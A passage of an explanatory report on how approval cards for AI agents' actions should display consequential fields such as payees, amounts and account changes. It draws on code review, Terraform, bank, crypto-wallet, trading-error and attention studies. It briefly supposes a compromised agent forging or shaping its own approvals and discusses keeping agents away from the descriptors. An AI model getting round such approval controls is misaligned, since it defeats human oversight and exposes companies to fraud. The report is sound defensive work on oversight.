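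Choosing fields for an approval card should be much easier than choosing lines of code. Almost any line in a program can contain a serious bug, while a payment tool has a fixed set of fields that a developer can classify in advance.

### When the pointer changes the search

An accurate pointer can still reduce the total number of errors found if the reviewer stops looking elsewhere. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. A third of the reviews started without any comments, a third with comments written by ChatGPT, and a third with comments that identified every planted problem. The researchers presented the last set as machine-generated to simulate a future tool that misses nothing.

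ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Reviewers who started from those comments found a median of 50%, the same as reviewers who had no help. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as the unaided reviewers did, they should have found roughly 70%. Instead, they mostly stayed near the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided group. They reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were minor, and they saved no time.

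Reviewers given the complete set of comments usually reported every planted problem. Relying on the comments works well when they cover every problem, but reviewers can't easily tell when they do. The ChatGPT model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably miss less, which may give developers even less reason to search for what it does miss.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments, but developers may not welcome this. In a trial at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred having the AI's review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code. The trial compared preferences, so it doesn't contradict the finding that starting with the AI's comments narrows reviewers' search.

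AI suggestions can also add work for reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment at Meta in which an AI drafted fixes in response to reviewers' comments. The fixes were meant for the code's author, but reviewers could see them, felt responsible for checking them and took longer to review. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens. Collapsing the agent's explanation on an approval card should save time for a similar reason.

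### Plans that state the effect

A diff shows how the text changed, and the reviewer has to work out what the change will do. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing servers and databases, shows more of the effect. An engineer describes the desired system in text files. Terraform compares this description with the existing system and prints a plan of the changes before making any.

Suppose an agent turns on encryption for a database by changing one word in the file, from "false" to "true". In a line diff this looks like a security improvement. With one common type of Amazon database, the plan would look like this, in shortened form:

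```text
  # aws_db_instance.invoices must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "invoices" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

To encrypt this database, Terraform would have to delete it and create an empty one, because Amazon can't encrypt it in place. The plan shows the replacement in the heading, marks the setting that causes it and includes the deletion in the totals at the bottom. It hides the settings that stay the same but shows how many there are. If Terraform can't predict a value, it prints "known after apply" instead of leaving the value out.

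Terraform can do this because the developers who connect it to Amazon's services have declared which settings force a replacement. These declarations resemble the declared field types discussed earlier, but describe what happens when a value changes. An engineer can also save the plan and have Terraform carry out exactly those steps. Terraform rejects the saved plan if its record of the system has changed since.

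The totals are less useful in a large plan. "31 to destroy" could mean 31 temporary test servers, or 30 of them and the invoice database. A better summary would give a separate count of the deletions that destroy data and name each one.

### Changes on an approval card

When an agent edits something that already exists, the card can borrow most of these conventions. For the supplier file, it might look like this:

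```text
CHANGE SUPPLIER RECORDS

Harlow Print: payee account
    Now        4471920356
    Proposed   8830172958
    Source     HP-2291.pdf (email attachment)

Also: all 50 records move under the heading "suppliers"

> Show 149 unchanged values
> Show the full text diff

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

The card groups the 50 identical moves into one line, so they no longer distract from the single exception. It puts the account change first, where Fregnan and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely to catch an error. The folded parts stay one click away, with a count of what they contain. Trusted code should compare the actual values before folding anything as unchanged, because a rule such as "ignore spaces" or "ignore generated files" can hide a consequential change.

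The evidence for this order comes from code review, where Fregnan and colleagues' participants spent many minutes on five files. A reviewer of an agent's proposed action may spend only seconds on a card that fits on one screen. Position could matter less there because everything is visible at once, or more if the reviewer is in a hurry.

The analogy is weaker for payments. A diff compares a file with its previous version, which someone has usually reviewed already. A payment has no previous version, so the application has to choose a comparison, such as the last payment to the same supplier or the supplier's record, and that choice affects which errors the reviewer can see. If the agent tries to pay invoice HP-2291 a second time, a comparison with the last payment will show the same account, amount and invoice number. A lack of changes is normally reassuring in a diff, but here it is a warning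 sign. The card would need a separate check for invoices that the company has already paid.

A new payee has no earlier payment to compare against, so an ordinary diff would mark all fourteen fields as additions, which is no more helpful than the JSON display. The card should say "No earlier payment to this payee", so that the reviewer doesn't mistake a missing comparison for a match. To check the account, the company needs information from outside its own records, such as the account holder's name according to the bank.

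## What have banks and crypto wallets learned about showing amounts and recipients?

Banks were asking customers to confirm an amount and a recipient long before AI agents made payments, and EU law now specifies what the customer must see. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out "dynamic linking", which ties an approval to one particular payment. A bank that has to authenticate a payer asks for at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone, and these produce a single-use code. For online payments, Article 5 adds four requirements:

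1. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that same amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

Banks must also protect the displayed information from tampering, but they can choose the technology. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

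Like the signed approval requests described earlier, the code would stop anyone from changing the Harlow Print account number after the bookkeeper approved the payment. But if the agent had proposed the wrong account from the start, the code would be valid for that account. Only the first requirement, the display, could stop that payment, and the bookkeeper would have to notice the error.

For a batch of payments, the code has to cover the total and the list of payees, but not how much each payee gets. If software swapped the amounts of an $18,400 payment to one supplier and a $900 payment to another, the total and the payees would stay the same. An approval card for a batch should therefore list each amount beside its recipient.

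The regulation also lets banks skip the code when the payee is on a list of trusted payees that the customer created, although adding a payee to the list requires a code. Banks can also skip it for payments of up to €30, within limits on the total value or number of such payments. These exemptions resemble the first-time and threshold rules discussed earlier. They spare customers many routine confirmations, but if a wrong account gets onto the trusted list, it can receive later payments without another check.

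### Do people check the account number?

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people notice an altered bank transfer. The study looked at systems in which the bank texts the customer the amount, the destination account and a code. The customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the bank's website.

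A follow-up paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), reports that 21% of users failed to notice when half the digits of the account number had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded. The first figure is probably closer to the risk from thieves, because they can't usually obtain an account number that differs from the intended one by a single digit.

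The old and new Harlow Print numbers differ in nine of their ten digits, so a person who compared them would probably notice. The bank customers had the correct number to compare with, but a bookkeeper who compares the card with the forged invoice will find that the two match.

Alzomai and colleagues concluded that people can't reliably verify long strings of digits and that software should do it for them. In their proposed system, the customer photographs the payment page, and the phone reads the details from the photo and compares them with the bank's text message. In a test with 12 people, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. An approval card wouldn't need the camera because the application already has both account numbers. It can compare them and print "Different from the account paid last month" above them.

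There is little newer evidence about bank transfers. In a bachelor's thesis, Kiakolaie (2024) tested a way to expose malware that draws a false screen over a banking transaction. Most participants could detect the attacks, but detection fell with age, and some participants found the method mentally demanding.

### Matching the name to the account

Even a careful reader can't tell who owns an account from its number, so banks offer payee-name checks. The payer enters a name and an account number, and before the payer confirms the payment, the payee's bank reports whether the two match. The usual answers are a match, a close match or no match. Britain's largest banks introduced these checks in 2020, and EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer them since October 2025.

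For the forged invoice, the result could look like this:

```text
Payee account    8830172958
Name checked     Harlow Print (from supplier record)
Bank's answer    NO MATCH
```

The application should take the name from the company's existing supplier record. If the agent took both the name and the account number from the forged invoice, a thief could open an account for a company called "Harlow Print Services", put that name on the invoice and get a match.

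A mismatch can also be harmless, because many businesses trade under a name that differs from the one on their bank account. If most mismatches are harmless, reviewers may learn to ignore them. The name check's effect on fraud losses is hard to isolate, because British banks also changed their fraud monitoring and their rules on refunding victims after 2020.

### Signing data that nobody can read

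Cryptocurrency wallets have a more basic display problem. A wallet holds the secret key that controls a person's assets and uses it to sign transactions. On Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, many transactions call a program known as a smart contract. The data for such a call might look like this:

```text
0xa9059cbb
0000000000000000000000005aaeb6053f3e94c9b9a09f33669435e7ef1beaed
000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000003b9aca00
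```

The first line identifies the function, "transfer". The second is the recipient's address, and the third is the amount, here 1,000 USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar each. Approving data like this without being able to read it is called blind signing. A mistake is expensive because nobody can reverse the transaction.

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion in assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. Bybit kept the assets in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction. The signers used a web page from a service called Safe{Wallet}, which the attackers had compromised. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction the signers approved replaced the wallet's program with one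 the attackers controlled.

The signers also had hardware wallets, separate devices that hold the key and have their own screens. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that these devices didn't show the full meaning of what the signers were approving. According to the security company CertiK, Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said he hadn't checked the data on his device before signing.

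The Bybit transaction used a standard format that splits the data into named fields, but Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) judges that it was still too complex for a person to verify. The most important field that the attackers changed was "operation", which determines whether the wallet calls another program or runs that program's code with control over the wallet.

The transaction changed who controlled the wallet, so neither the amount nor the recipient would have revealed this danger. A card for such an action needs to show the sentence "This gives another program full control of the wallet". Requiring several approvals didn't help much, because all the signers relied on the same false page. A second reviewer for large payments has the same weakness if both reviewers see a card from the same compromised source.

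### Declaring what each function shows

The wallet industry's alternative to blind signing is clear signing, in which the wallet translates the data into labelled values. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a format for the instructions wallets need to do this. For each function, someone who knows the contract, usually its developer, writes a descriptor listing which fields to show, what to call them and how to format them. The descriptor is separate from the contract, so it also works for contracts already in use.

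The tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* uses a currency swap as its example. In simplified form, the descriptor contains these instructions:

```text
function   swapExactTokensForTokens
intent     "Swap"

parameter       label                format
amountIn        "Send"               amount of first token in path
amountOutMin    "Receive minimum"    amount of last token in path
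to              "Recipient"          address, or a trusted name
deadline        "Expires"            date
```

Before using a descriptor, the wallet checks that it applies to the contract's address and blockchain. It matches the function, splits the data into parameters and formats each one. For example, the raw amount 1,000,000,000 becomes 1,000 USDC, because USDC has six decimal places. The wallet can then show this card:

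```text
SWAP

Send               1,000 USDC
Receive minimum    0.42 WETH
Recipient          0x1234...7890
Expires            2026-01-01 00:00
```

WETH is a token that represents ether, Ethereum's currency. The wallet doesn't show the function's third parameter, "path", on its own line, but uses it to identify which tokens the two amounts are in.

The format can also translate technically accurate values that most people would misunderstand. People often let a contract spend tokens on their behalf, and an unlimited permission is typically written as a 78-digit number. The descriptor can set a threshold above which the wallet shows "Unlimited" instead. An agent's approval card could do the same for a permission that lasts until the year 9999.

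Each field also has a visibility setting of "always", "never" or "optional". Two other rules depend on the field's value. One hides the field when it has an expected value and shows it otherwise. The other always hides the field, but the wallet should raise an error if the value isn't on an approved list. Both are safer than hiding a field without checking its value. In the Harlow Print payment, the application could collapse the retry policy when it is "exponential", which is normal for this company, and show it when it is anything else.

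A descriptor can still produce a misleading summary. The tutorial recommends adding a one-sentence version, which for its example is "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". The sentence omits the recipient, so it would read the same if the WETH went to a thief. The standard requires wallets to show either the sentence or the separate fields, and only encourages them to make both available. A payment tool that used such a sentence would have the same problem as the one-line request to pay Harlow Print.

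Shortened addresses are another weak point because a thief can generate a different address that looks the same when shortened. An address such as "0x5aAe...eAed" shows only eight of the 40 characters after the "0x". If capitalization is ignored, eight characters have about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a computer to find a match. Castillo and colleagues recommend showing the full address beside any name that replaces it, but the standard leaves shortening to each device.

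### Adoption and gaps

The hardware wallet company Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023 and later turned it into ERC-7730. On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation launched it as an open standard and became the neutral steward of the public registry of descriptors. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) lists the wallet makers MetaMask, Trezor and Keycard among the contributors. For its "Earn" programme, Ledger rejects any app that triggers even one contract call without clear signing.

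The standard was still a draft in late 2026, although its second version was in use. It can't help with a contract that nobody has described, and a published descriptor may cover only some of a contract's functions. Wallets also have to support it, and Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* notes that many don't even do basic decoding. The research company Four Pillars lists developers' incentives to write descriptors as an open question.

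Complex transactions are still hard to display clearly. One call may contain another, and a wallet that can't decode the inner call may show only a hash, a string of characters that doesn't tell a person what the call does. An attacker could therefore hide a harmful action inside a call that looks harmless. The standard includes guidance on displaying several actions together, but *Implement ERC-7730* still lists support for such batches as future work.

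Someone also has to check the descriptors. Anyone can submit one, and a dishonest author could label a dangerous field as something harmless. The registry runs automated tests and its maintainers screen submissions, but inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has audited the descriptor. Independent auditors can publish signed statements that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet provider decides whose statements to trust. Even an accurate descriptor can mislead users if it relies on outside information such as a token's name, because the creator of a worthless token can name it "USDT" after a well-known one.

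The company that runs the application could write the descriptors for an agent's tools itself or review those from tool developers. This would be easier than maintaining a public registry because a company uses far fewer tools than there are contracts on Ethereum. The agent should have no access to the descriptors, for the same reason that it shouldn't write the card.

### Does readable data change what people sign?

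*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that added a plain-language summary, highlighted important fields and colour-coded the risk. Participants, who had all used a wallet before, decided whether to sign six simulated requests. The paper reports 128 participants, but its percentages fit 52 people with the ordinary screen and 51 with the enhanced one.

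| Request | Researchers' risk rating | Signed with ordinary screen | Signed with enhanced screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The enhanced screen lowered the unsafe approval rate and raised the approval rate for both low-risk requests, so it didn't simply make people refuse more. It did make them warier of the token swap, which is a common and often legitimate action. The reduction for unlimited spending is unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction for phishing is less certain, because with 52 and 51 people, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

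The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from readable fields. The enhanced screen also labelled both dangerous requests as high-risk, and participants mentioned these labels more than anything else. One called them "the first thing I look at". People who followed the labels could have done well without reading the amount or the recipient. Following the labels works as long as they are right, but one participant worried that a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

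In Qin and Duan's earlier survey of 50 people, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, while few checked the expiry date or the network. If those answers are accurate, people already look for the two fields in the European payment rules. They need more help with fields whose importance isn't obvious, such as the spending limit or Bybit's "operation".

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

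On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700.

The trader then checked one field that should have shown the total value. Because a price feed was unavailable, the software used a price of -1, so the field showed -58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them. The software should have displayed "price unavailable" instead of calculating a value from a placeholder price.

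The trader then saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which regulates the bank's financial soundness, gives the same figures for the order size and the warnings. It adds that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which traders can't override. The trader dismissed all the others at once without scrolling.

Most of the warnings concerned individual shares. One concerned the whole order but could not show the total, and read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the total value.) A better pop-up would have shown the size of the order in a single line at the top and collapsed the repetitive warnings below it.

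But clutter doesn't explain the last failure. After the hard blocks had removed $248 billion of orders, the trader saw a final confirmation with the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The total was the consequential field, and it had almost nothing around it. It was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked OK. By then the trader had checked a number that looked right and dismissed the warnings, so the final click may have felt like a formality.

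The trader found the error about ten minutes later on a different screen, which showed the desk's overall exposure. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

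The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the bank gave the London desk a $4 billion limit eleven days after the error. A similar limit for the invoice-paying agent could block any payment above, say, $50,000, even if the reviewer approved it. The limit would have to be well above normal payments, so it wouldn't stop the $18,400 one.

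### Approving an agent's purchases in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed approvals for purchases by AI agents. In the design Google described at launch, a buyer who is present sees the final cart, with the items and the price, and signs it. This "cart mandate" resembles dynamic linking but also covers the items. A buyer who won't be present signs an "intent mandate" in advance that describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price.

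With the intent mandate, the buyer approves rules instead of a particular purchase. The final merchant and price may not be decided yet, so no display can show them. The consequential fields are then the limits on who may receive money, how much, how often and until when. If a company authorised its agent to "pay Harlow Print up to $20,000", a payment to either account could satisfy the rule. If the rule named account 4471920356, a payment to the new account would break it and go back to the bookkeeper.

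Kodathala and colleagues, who tested attacks on the protocol, argue that an approval protects an agent's action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A mandate signed in advance can meet the first condition, but meets the second only to the extent that its limits are precise.

### The fields they chose, and the losses

Where the action is a simple transfer, banks and wallets have settled on nearly the same fields. Wallets add others when the action does something else:

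| Action | Fields to show |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer under the EU rules | Amount, payee |
| Token transfer in ERC-7730's example | Amount and token, recipient |
| Token swap in the tutorial's example | Amount sent, minimum received, recipient, expiry |
| Permission to spend tokens in ERC-7730's example | Who may spend, and the amount or "Unlimited" |

Wallet designers set the fields separately for each function, and this approach suits AI agents because their tools do much more than move money. An amount and a recipient would be little help to someone reviewing a file deletion or a change to who can open a folder. Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, in which showing only the payee and amount had drawbacks, suggest that these two fields can be too few even for payments.

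None of these experiments measured money lost, so they can't show that a better display alone reduces losses. Banks also use codes, fraud monitoring and limits, which makes the display's separate effect hard to estimate. At Citigroup, the value field, the warnings and the final confirmation didn't stop any of the mistaken order, but automatic controls blocked or suspended more than $400 billion of it.

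## How can a display make someone look at a particular field?

Citigroup's trader clicked OK even though the final confirmation clearly showed the total. Putting the right field in plain view, as that confirmation did, is the mildest option. A designer can also colour or animate the field, keep the Approve button inactive for a few seconds, or keep it inactive until the reviewer has done something with the field. GitHub uses the last method when someone deletes a repository, which holds a project's files and history. The owner has to type the repository's name first.

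*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments comparing "attractors", which are display features meant to draw people's eyes to the one field of a security dialog that should decide their answer.

### Position and size

Changing a field's position adds no time to the review, and the code review experiment with swapped files suggests that position matters for at least some errors. The evidence from security dialogs is weaker. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, Bravo-Lillo's dissertation, reports a test in which 1,264 people saw a request to install software. The dialog advised them to install it only if they trusted the publisher, and this advice came either before or after some less useful text. When the publisher was suspicious, people were somewhat less likely to refuse if the advice came last. This result was barely statistically significant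 (p = 0.045), and the position of the advice had no measurable effect on whether people could name the publisher afterwards.

Designers have even less evidence to guide them when choosing a size or an animation. Leung and Cockburn (2021), in *Design Framework for Interactive Highlighting Techniques*, point out that studies measure different things and describe the effects they test imprecisely. One study's "fast" movement repeats twice a second, and another's at least three times. A highlight also has to be noticeable without distracting people from everything else, and many studies measure only how noticeable it is.

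### Attractors on first sight

For their first experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website. It showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. Some people saw the publisher "Microsoft Corporation", and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog, and each saw one version of it. These are the main ones:

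| Treatment of the publisher's name | Installed from fake publisher | Installed from real publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No attractor | 61% | 63% |
| Second pop-up asks the user to look at the name | 55% | 68% |
| Yellow text on black | 39% | 65% |
| User must move the mouse across the name | 36% | 56% |
| User must retype the name | 32% | 60% |
| Highlight moves to the name, with a five-second delay | 31% | 60% |
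| Name disappears and returns letter by letter | 30% | 56% |

Without an attractor, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real thing. The extra pop-up helped little, probably because people could click OK without looking at the name. Colour did nearly as well as the techniques that held people up. (The improvement from moving the mouse, which the researchers call "swiping", could be due to chance.)

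A display can get a reviewer to read a field without changing the decision, if the reviewer doesn't think that a strange value there matters. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick the misspelled name out of a list, so they had read it. In pilot tests, people who installed the software after retyping the name often said that their antivirus software would protect them.

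### Attractors after many repetitions

A reviewer of an agent's actions sees the same card again and again, so their reaction after many repetitions matters more than their first. In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, the emphasised field contained only a useless count of dialogs dismissed so far. Halfway through, it changed to an instruction to press No and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, only 14% of people with the plain dialog and 15% with the coloured one followed it, compared with 58% of those who had to swipe over the field and 73% of those who had to retype it.

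This experiment couldn't separate resistance to habituation from a general advantage, because everyone had seen many dialogs. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), therefore varied the number of dialogs that came before the instruction. The dissertation gives the results for 2,567 people:

| Attractor | Noticed after 1 dialog | Noticed after 20 | Noticed after 150 seconds of dialogs | Median time on the 20th |
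|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 21% | 7% | 1.2 s |
| Colour | 51% | 14% | 12% | 1.0 s |
| Moving highlight and delay | 83% | 60% | 44% | 6.8 s |
| Letter-by-letter reveal | 77% | 55% | 56% | 7.0 s |
| Swiping | 58% | 55% | 59% | 3.9 s |
| Retyping | 71% | 87% | 87% | 12.9 s |

By the twentieth dialog, any benefit of colour was gone. The delays worked best at first and then became less effective, presumably because people learned to look elsewhere while they waited. Only the two techniques that made people act on the field itself were about as effective at the twentieth dialog as at the first.

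The 87% for retyping probably overstates how well it protects attention, though, because people who are tired of retyping sentences have a strong reason to look for a way to finish early. The experiment also took only minutes, and missing the instruction had no bad consequences.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the plain and swiping versions, with less encouraging results. More people again noticed the instruction with the swiping dialog than with the plain one, but the share fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after twenty. With the plain dialog, it fell from 28% to 15%. Swiping therefore seems to increase attention without preventing habituation.

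In a second study, Busse and colleagues asked 1,236 people to decide whether to open messages, with instructions to accept only those signed by the University of Bonn. Some were told they would earn 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lose the whole bonus if they accepted a message from an unknown signer. Having a bonus at stake lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Swiping made a clear difference only for people who had first seen twenty harmless dialogs. A bookkeeper has more than 50 cents at stake, which is some reason to expect them to do better than the people in these experiments, but only if the card makes it obvious that the money could be lost.

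### When people look but can't judge

Web browsers have for years used a mild attractor, showing the domain (the part of a web address that identifies the site's owner) in black and the rest in grey. This should expose a phishing page, a copy of a real site made to steal passwords, because the copy has to use a different domain.

In *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011) showed 22 people 16 web pages, half of them fraudulent, and asked how safe each one was. They then asked everyone to judge the pages again while concentrating on the address bar. Some people habitually judged a site by its content and brand, some by its address, and some by both. Highlighting helped one of these groups somewhat and the others much less. But every address had a highlighted domain, so the study couldn't separate the effect of highlighting from the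 effect of being told where to look.

*Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?* (Xiong, Proctor and colleagues, 2017) compared web pages with and without domain highlighting in an online study of 320 people. Before any instruction about the address bar, participants rated fraudulent pages as safe 48% of the time with highlighting and 50% without. After the instruction, they did so 30% of the time with highlighting and 33% without. Telling people where to look seems to have helped far more than highlighting did, but participants always received the instruction second, so practice may account for part of the gain.

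In a smaller laboratory experiment with eye tracking, the highlighted domains did attract people's gaze. Xiong and colleagues conclude that many people looked at the domain but didn't know how to use it. An account number is even harder to judge, because someone may know that Twitter's address isn't "twiller.org", but hardly anyone knows by heart which of two ten-digit numbers belongs to Harlow Print. Printing the new number in red would attract the bookkeeper's eye, but the bookkeeper couldn't interpret it without the old number beside it.

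Retyping a field is useful when its value means something to the reviewer. People choose meaningful names for repositories, so an engineer who has to type "invoices-production" before a deletion has a fair chance of realising that it should have been "invoices-test". An account number such as 8830172958 has no such meaning, so a bookkeeper can retype a thief's number correctly without noticing that it is the wrong account.

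### Warnings that change their appearance

Another way to reduce habituation is to keep changing how the warning looks, which requires no extra action from the reviewer. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues described earlier, students whose warnings kept changing still refused a high share of risky apps after three weeks. That is better evidence than a test in which people click through warnings for a few minutes.

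A display may have to keep changing to hold people's attention. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new warning design made people alert again, but their habituation returned when the old design did. Habituation may also spread between notifications that look alike, so an approval card probably shouldn't resemble the ordinary messages in the chat program that delivers it.

Varying the layout of a card with fourteen fields would slow down practised reviewers, who find the account quickly because it is always in the same place. It seems better to leave the fields where they are and vary the border or background. Better still, the appearance can change when the facts do. A red panel that appears only when an account has changed is novel because it is rare, and it also signals the change.

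### Questions that make the reviewer think

An attractor gets a field read, while a cognitive forcing function is meant to make a person reason about a machine's advice before accepting it. The idea comes from disciplines such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one. Forcing functions are intended to reduce overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe an influential 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

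In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported the first test of forcing functions on an AI's plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing one, or irrelevant extra steps. People rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their group, and then rated it again:

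- One group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it.
- A second group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group did both exercises.
- A fourth group just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase people's reported mental effort. Combining the two questions gave no clear benefit and may have done harm. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, though, so a company that relied on its staff's preference would probably pick the less effective question.

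For the forged invoice, the answer to the question about assumptions is that the agent assumed Harlow Print had really changed banks. A bookkeeper who puts this into words is close to phoning to check. But Ghosh and colleagues' participants had about an hour for five tasks, while people clicking through approvals may pick any answer that gets them past the question. None of the answers in the experiment counted as wrong, so software couldn't have detected people doing this.

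### What stronger techniques cost

The most visible drawback is the added time. By the twentieth dialog, swiping added 2.7 seconds to the median response and retyping added 11.7. For someone who answers 100 requests a day, that is under five minutes for swiping and almost twenty for retyping. The first dialog takes much longer, at 39 seconds for swiping and 57 for retyping, because people have to work out what to do. Retyping an account number should take less time, because it is shorter than the sentences these people retyped.

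Some techniques also discourage people from approving harmless actions. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' second experiment, participants saw requests for permission to access files. With the plain dialog, 57% granted a harmless request, but only 23% (7 of 30) did when they had to retype the permission. Lengthening a delay from five seconds to ten lowered approval of harmless requests about as much as approval of dangerous ones. Reviewers who refuse because approving is tedious will hold up legitimate payments without being any better at spotting fraud.

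Others will try to get around the typing requirement. The researchers had to disable pasting so that people couldn't copy the text without reading it. An agent's user may have an easier way to avoid typing, which is to turn approvals off in the settings. Most Claude Code users had already turned off at least some approval prompts, even though those took only one click to answer.

A technique also loses its value as a signal if every card uses it. If only one payment in fifty has a box to fill in, the reviewer can tell that something is unusual, but a box on every payment becomes routine. The attractor experiments didn't test this, because each person saw the same treatment on every dialog. They do show that colour, the easiest technique to add to every card, is the one that loses all its effect with repetition.

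### The changed account and the amount

For Harlow Print, the amount needs only the mild techniques. The application can show it near the top in large type, beside the range of recent payments, so the bookkeeper can judge it at a glance. If the amount fell well outside that range, the application could hide it, ask the bookkeeper to type the total from the invoice, and compare the two. This would catch an agent that had read 18,400 as 184,000, whereas retyping the number on the card would only copy the error.

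The changed account deserves the strongest technique, and the forced action should be the check that can expose the fraud, a call to the supplier:

```text
PAY AN INVOICE

! PAYEE ACCOUNT HAS CHANGED
    Last paid    4471920356
    Proposed     8830172958
    Source       HP-2291.pdf (email attachment)

    Call Harlow Print on the number in your supplier
    records, not the number on the invoice.
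    Who confirmed the new account?  [                ]

AMOUNT           USD 18,400.00
    Last six payments: 11,200 to 19,750

> Show the other fields

[ Approve: needs a name ]   [ Reject ]
```

The Reject button works immediately, as the safe option did in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' installation and permission experiments. The bookkeeper could invent a name, and the software couldn't detect it. But the name stays on record with the payment, and recording a lie is a bigger step than clicking a button. Busse and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study of email warnings that told users other people could read their answers. Those warnings resisted habituation, although Busse and colleagues think the auditing takes too much work for many everyday uses.

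The work here is manageable because the panel rarely appears. At the invented rates used earlier, 1,000 payments would include about 20 genuine changes of account and two wrong accounts, of which the software would flag an average of 1.8 as new. The bookkeeper would therefore make about 22 calls, which would take 110 minutes at five minutes each. Retyping the account number on every payment would take about as long, 100 minutes at six seconds each, but it wouldn't involve asking suppliers whether the accounts are theirs.

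## Does highlighting uncertain or suspect parts help people find errors?

The panel about the changed account appears because somebody foresaw that danger and wrote a rule for it. Nobody can foresee every error, so software that finds and highlights suspect values by itself would be useful. Researchers have tried this with AI-written code, translations and answers to questions. The highlights sometimes made people faster, but there is little evidence that they helped people catch more errors.

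### What a highlight can measure

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software can record the probability of the token the model chose and highlight the low values. To score a whole word of n tokens, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combine the probabilities p1 to pn like this:

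```text
uncertainty = 1 - exp( (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pn) / n )
```

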